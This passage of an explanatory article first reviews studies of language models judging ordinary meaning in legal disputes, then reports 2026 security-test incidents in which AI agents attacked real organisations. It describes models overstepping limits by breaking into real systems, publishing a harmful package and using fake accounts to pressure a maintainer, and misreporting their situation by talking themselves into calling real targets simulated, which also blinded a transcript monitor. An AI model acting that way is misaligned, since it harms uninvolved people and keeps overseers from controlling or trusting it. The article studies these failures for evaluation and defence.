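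Purushothama and colleagues measured how well each model's probabilities predicted the share of people who said "covered". They used $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in those shares explained by a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities. $R^2$ was 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the largest instruction-tuned Llama model, both with the plain yes/no question. No other model exceeded 0.27 with any form of the question.

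GPT-4's probabilities also predicted which side most people took in 83% of the disputes. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found similar accuracy but drew a more favourable conclusion. He used questions from real American cases and compared models with both judges and laypeople. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concludes that the models predict what people agree on about as well as judges do, but no better. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that errs a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

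Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of the model. If a judge would use the model instead of intuition, equal accuracy is respectable. If the judge would use both, the model needs to be right in the cases where the judge is wrong, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often it is.

Newer models seem to have improved more in stability than in agreement with people. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new human judgments on similar disputes and tested GPT-5. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly stable across rewordings when it reasoned first, but it still didn't match people's judgments well. Testing only whether a model's answers change with the wording would miss this disagreement.

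Models and people agreed more closely on a related legal question. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared their answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, another standard that courts borrow from ordinary people. The models' answers tended to align with people's, although they differed by a statistically significant amount on 19 questions and by an extreme amount on four. On one of those four, about the detention of immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer 94% of the time. The models' answers also varied less than people's and appeared to favour governments and companies. The reduced variation matters especially in open cases, because a court that sees ten similar answers may assume that the public agrees too.

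### The bathtub full of paint

One of the 138 disputes shows what the earlier checks add. Belinda's home insurance covers "Escape of Water", which the policy defines as damage from a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. When Purushothama and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether she was covered, it gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered". Only 17% of people said she was covered.

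The first check is whether human readers think the claim could be decided either way. With about 30 people per dispute, the 17% who answered "covered" are roughly five people. They may have reasoned that paint is mostly water, or that a leaking tub is the kind of accident the policy is meant to cover. Neither argument is absurd, but the definition requires water, and most readers apparently did not think paint qualified. The case for "not covered" is much stronger than the case against calling chess a sport. It would help to know how many people would accept either answer, but the survey didn't measure this.

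The second check is to see what changes the model's answer. Rewording alone may reveal little, since GPT-4 usually kept its verdict in at least seven of the nine forms. The framing seems more likely to matter. The prompt told the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is plainly an internal source, so the prompt directs attention to a requirement that Belinda meets and away from the one she probably doesn't. Purushothama and colleagues added this instruction, which wasn't in the materials from the human study, so the people who judged Belinda's claim may have considered the whole definition.

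Two small changes would test this explanation. First, the evaluator could replace "internal source" with "water" in the question and keep the story the same. If GPT-4 then answers "not covered", the choice of phrase decided the label. Second, the evaluator could keep the question the same and fill the tub with water instead of paint. Belinda should then be covered. If the probabilities are about the same as with paint, the model is giving little or no weight to the requirement of water. Each version needs several runs, with "yes" and "no" in both orders.

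A court could accurately report that GPT-4 answers that the claim is covered when asked about the term "internal source". Reporting that ordinary speakers would consider the claim covered would contradict the only evidence about ordinary speakers. A careful judge would quote the whole definition, identify the disputed word, and list every prompt with the model's version, the date and all the answers. The judge would also report the survey separately and give their own reason for the result.

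Reporting only a verdict would also hide disagreement among readers, which matters legally. Under a common rule of contract law, courts read an unclear term against whoever drafted it, normally the insurer in an insurance case. Belinda's lawyer would therefore benefit from showing that readers are divided. A survey in which half the people said "covered" would show this much better than one in which 17% did, and a model's single yes would not show any division.

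### The argument over using models at all

Supporters compare using models with the methods judges use now. Newsom points out that his queries cost nothing, while judges and lawyers lack the time and money to run surveys. He also argues that judges seldom explain why they choose one dictionary definition over another, while he published his questions and the models' full answers so that anyone can read them and object.

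Critics answer that publishing a prompt doesn't show how many others someone tried first. A lawyer who knows that answers change with the wording can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives the answer they want, a practice critics call "prompt shopping". Newsom replies that lawyers can shop for dictionaries too. He is right, but a lawyer can try far more prompts than dictionaries. It would help if the parties had to agree on the models and questions in advance, or if each side submitted its own wording and the court reported all the results.

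Supporters also dispute how unstable the answers are. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a defence of using models, objects that Choi reports how widely the results spread but not how often the verdict changes, which is what matters in court. This criticism of Choi's study is fair, but it doesn't apply to *Prompting from the bench*, which counts changed verdicts, though mostly in much weaker models than a judge would use today. *Generative Gap Filling* adds that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it. To do that, courts would need to vary the wording and repeat the question, because the model's token probabilities alone aren't enough, as Purushothama and colleagues stress.

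A deeper objection is that the method may not measure ordinary meaning even when the answers are stable. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that large training data and fluent answers don't show that a model captures ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked for a definition repeats what people have written about a word, such as dictionary entries, instead of summarising how they use it.

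Newsom's example fits this suspicion. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT and Bard both defined it in almost the same words. The similarity doesn't prove that either model took its definition from Wikipedia, but it makes their agreement weak evidence of how millions of speakers use the word. The judge may also have received one party's definition presented as a neutral one.

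There may also be no single ordinary meaning to find. Newsom noticed that ChatGPT described a toboggan only as a sled, although in parts of the American South the word also means a knitted hat. In that case, a court can ask where the speaker lives. But two neighbours may disagree about what "landscaping" covers, and a perfect summary of usage would report their disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model's single answer then shifts the power to decide what the word means from an accountable judge to the company that built the model. Newsom largely avoided this by giving his own reasons and treating the model's answers as one more piece of evidence. A judge who quoted only ChatGPT's "Yes" would have left the choice between a broad and a narrow definition to the model.

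## Application: an agent deciding whether its targets are real

An *agent*, a language model that works through a long task by using software tools, usually acts on its own labels before anyone reads them, whereas a judge who asks a model what "landscaping" means still decides the case. In 2026, several agents in security tests had to classify the computer systems they encountered as either part of the exercise or real systems that belonged to someone else, and some attacked real companies.

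The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Developers use them to find out how well a model can hack before they release it. A good practice network looks like a real one, so an agent that finds a login page or a customer database still has little evidence of which kind it has reached.

Unlike the question about chess, the question of whether a server belongs to a real company has a factual answer, and a phone call to the owner could settle it. Until the agent gets more information, either label may be defensible.

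### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which one of the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of these affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. Every prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

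| Model | What it reached | How it interpreted the evidence | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised a real system in all four runs, but in two reasoned that the company must belong to the exercise | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, where it published a harmful package | Wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Continued, and 15 real systems installed the package |
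| An internal research model | A company with no connection to the exercise | Treated the company's system as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that it was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 had weak reasons for returning to "simulation". It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the year on the systems' clocks, correctly set to 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. The date may have looked invented because a model's training text ends some time before its release.

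Anthropic revised this account in September. Its first search had missed some transcripts, one of which recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party. This brought the total to seven runs. The company also regretted making strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had based them on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness. A correction on 10 September changed the time the package was online from 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the internal model had got into from several to one.

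Most of the evidence about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that run. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

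### How far the prompt fixed the category

Unlike a role or a hint about the asker's view, the claim that there was no internet access is relevant to whether the targets were real. The claim was false, but the models had good reason to trust its source, and a person with the same briefing would also have started by assuming the targets were simulated. As Anthropic points out, exercises often include realistic details, so realism isn't clear evidence that a target is real.

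However, the models could check part of the briefing. If an agent reaches what looks like a working public website, either the briefing's claim about internet access is false or the exercise includes an imitation of the internet. If the claim is false, the agent has less reason to trust the rest of the briefing.

The prompts also left out which systems the models were allowed to attack. Whether a system is real doesn't settle this, because the owner of a real system may have agreed to the attack and a simulated system may be off limits. Opus 4.7's mistakes were mostly about permission. Anthropic paused copies of its transcript at various points and asked the model whether the company was real and whether it had authorisation to attack. 89% of the time, it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time, that it had authorisation. The explanation it rated most likely, with an average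 probability of 47%, was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted.

### When the evidence stopped being balanced

How much a piece of evidence $E$ should change the label depends on how likely it is under each one:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{real})}{P(E\mid\text{simulated})}$$

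The last fraction is close to 1 for a convincing login page, so the odds hardly change. It is also about 1, or slightly higher, for a clock that shows the correct year, because a real system would almost certainly show it. The date therefore gave Mythos 5 no reason to consider a simulation more likely.

Small pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose the briefing makes "simulated" 99 times as likely as "real", and the agent then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real become 243 to 99, or a 71% chance. An agent that dismisses each observation because an elaborate simulation could have produced it stays at 1%. In practice the observations are seldom independent, because one complete copy of the internet would explain all of them. The internal model settled on that explanation, which requires somebody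 to have built such a copy for a hacking exercise.

To look for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated after 72% and did not address whether the output was real after 27%.

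Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the separate copies hadn't read that they were in a simulation and had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. A fairer comparison would give a fresh copy the original prompt and the evidence, but none of the earlier reasoning.

The researchers interrupted copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. This drop is harder to excuse because the briefing stayed the same and the evidence for a real internet had grown. The transcript also accumulated the model's own reasoning and actions, which probably influenced its later answers, as an earlier "yes" or "no" can.

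The internal model made more effort to find out whether its targets were real. It ran tests, and in its reasoning it counted 31% of the results as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Separate copies counted 66% as signs of a real system. Some of the evidence was puzzling, such as a reply that arrived too fast for a real connection. The model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of this stretch.

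### Why a low chance of "real" can rule out an action

An agent can act before deciding whether its targets are real by comparing the losses each action would cause in either case. The losses and probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost if simulated | Cost if real | Expected cost at a 0.05% chance of "real" | At 1% | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
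| Continue the attack | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Pause and ask which systems are permitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abandon the exercise | 5 | 0 | about 5 | 4.95 | 4.75 | 2.5 |

At a 1% chance, "simulated" is almost certainly the right label, but continuing is expected to cost ten times as much as asking. If asking costs $c$ under either label and the attack costs $H$ when the target is real, continuing is cheaper only when

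$$P(\text{real}) < \frac{c}{H}$$

which is 0.1% here.

In one exchange that Anthropic published, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Given the values in the table, the attack would not be justified at either estimate. The model also replied that it was only registering an account at that point. That was fair, but the account was for publishing the harmful package. In similar exchanges where it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

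Working on the assigned target, looking up who owns a system, asking, and stopping would all have been acceptable whether the internet was real or simulated. Publishing harmful software where strangers might install it would have been unacceptable if the internet was real. On five occasions, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would *work* in either case. None of those steps was harmful in itself, but knowing that a step would work in both cases doesn't establish that it would be acceptable in both.

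One objection is that an agent can rarely get the chance of "real" below 0.1%, so it would refuse every exercise and nobody could measure its abilities. The evaluator can prevent this by isolating the network, listing the permitted systems, and making it easy for the agent to ask questions or stop. When Anthropic's researchers gave the internal model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns in every replay that started where it lost its original target. In replays that started later, while it was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task before it attacked anyone, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

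### Which cues changed the label, and which changed the action

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from chosen points. This applies the earlier wording test to an agent, except that most of the edits add information and so should have an effect.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the target is real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
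| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to use only the permitted systems | It stopped in 90% when the reminder came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A public record of a long-established business | It interacted with the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
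| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access is not permitted | It interacted with the system in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user forbidding access | It never interacted with the system |

In the first row, the label changed but the action did not. An evaluator who asked Mythos 5 only whether the target was real would have concluded that the extra evidence worked. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real. More evidence of this made no difference, but evidence about permission did.

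The replays also weaken the most reassuring result from July. When the researchers restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if it keeps repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. When the researchers started its reasoning with a sentence asserting that the system was real, it stopped every time. A neutral sentence in the same place raised the rate to 14%, so inserting any text may have had some effect.

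The wording of a question about the setting can also change the answer. The researchers found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers ordinarily, and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply.

An agent's account of its setting can also mislead a judge model that checks its work. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after a run and flags dangerous actions. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, in which the model kept repeating that everything was simulated. That rose to about 50% when the monitor saw only the instructions, actions and results. But hiding the reasoning isn't always better. The monitor caught the internal model only because that model had written about the harm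 it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either version flags something, would therefore be safer.

### Do newer models judge their setting better?

In July, only the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considered this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so their age may have nothing to do with the outcome.

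To compare models more evenly, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the systems or the people as fake, so the exercises can't show how often the newer models would mistake a real system for a fake one. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this habit, since many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is in doubt.

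In a separate but similar test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began this attack in 83% of replays from the same point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

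Timing mattered here too, as a warning is evidently much more useful before the agent has committed to a plan. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that inserting an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack lowered the 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

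AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are improved training and *evaluation awareness*, which METR (2026) defines as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. If a model holds back because it has recognised a test, its good results may not carry over to real use. Mythos 5 had the opposite problem, since it used the label "simulation" to justify attacks on real systems. Evaluators can look for both problems by running two versions of the same task, one with cues that suggest a test and one with cues that suggest real use, with the same list of permitted systems. The agent may reasonably label the two versions differently, but it should stay within the permitted systems in both.
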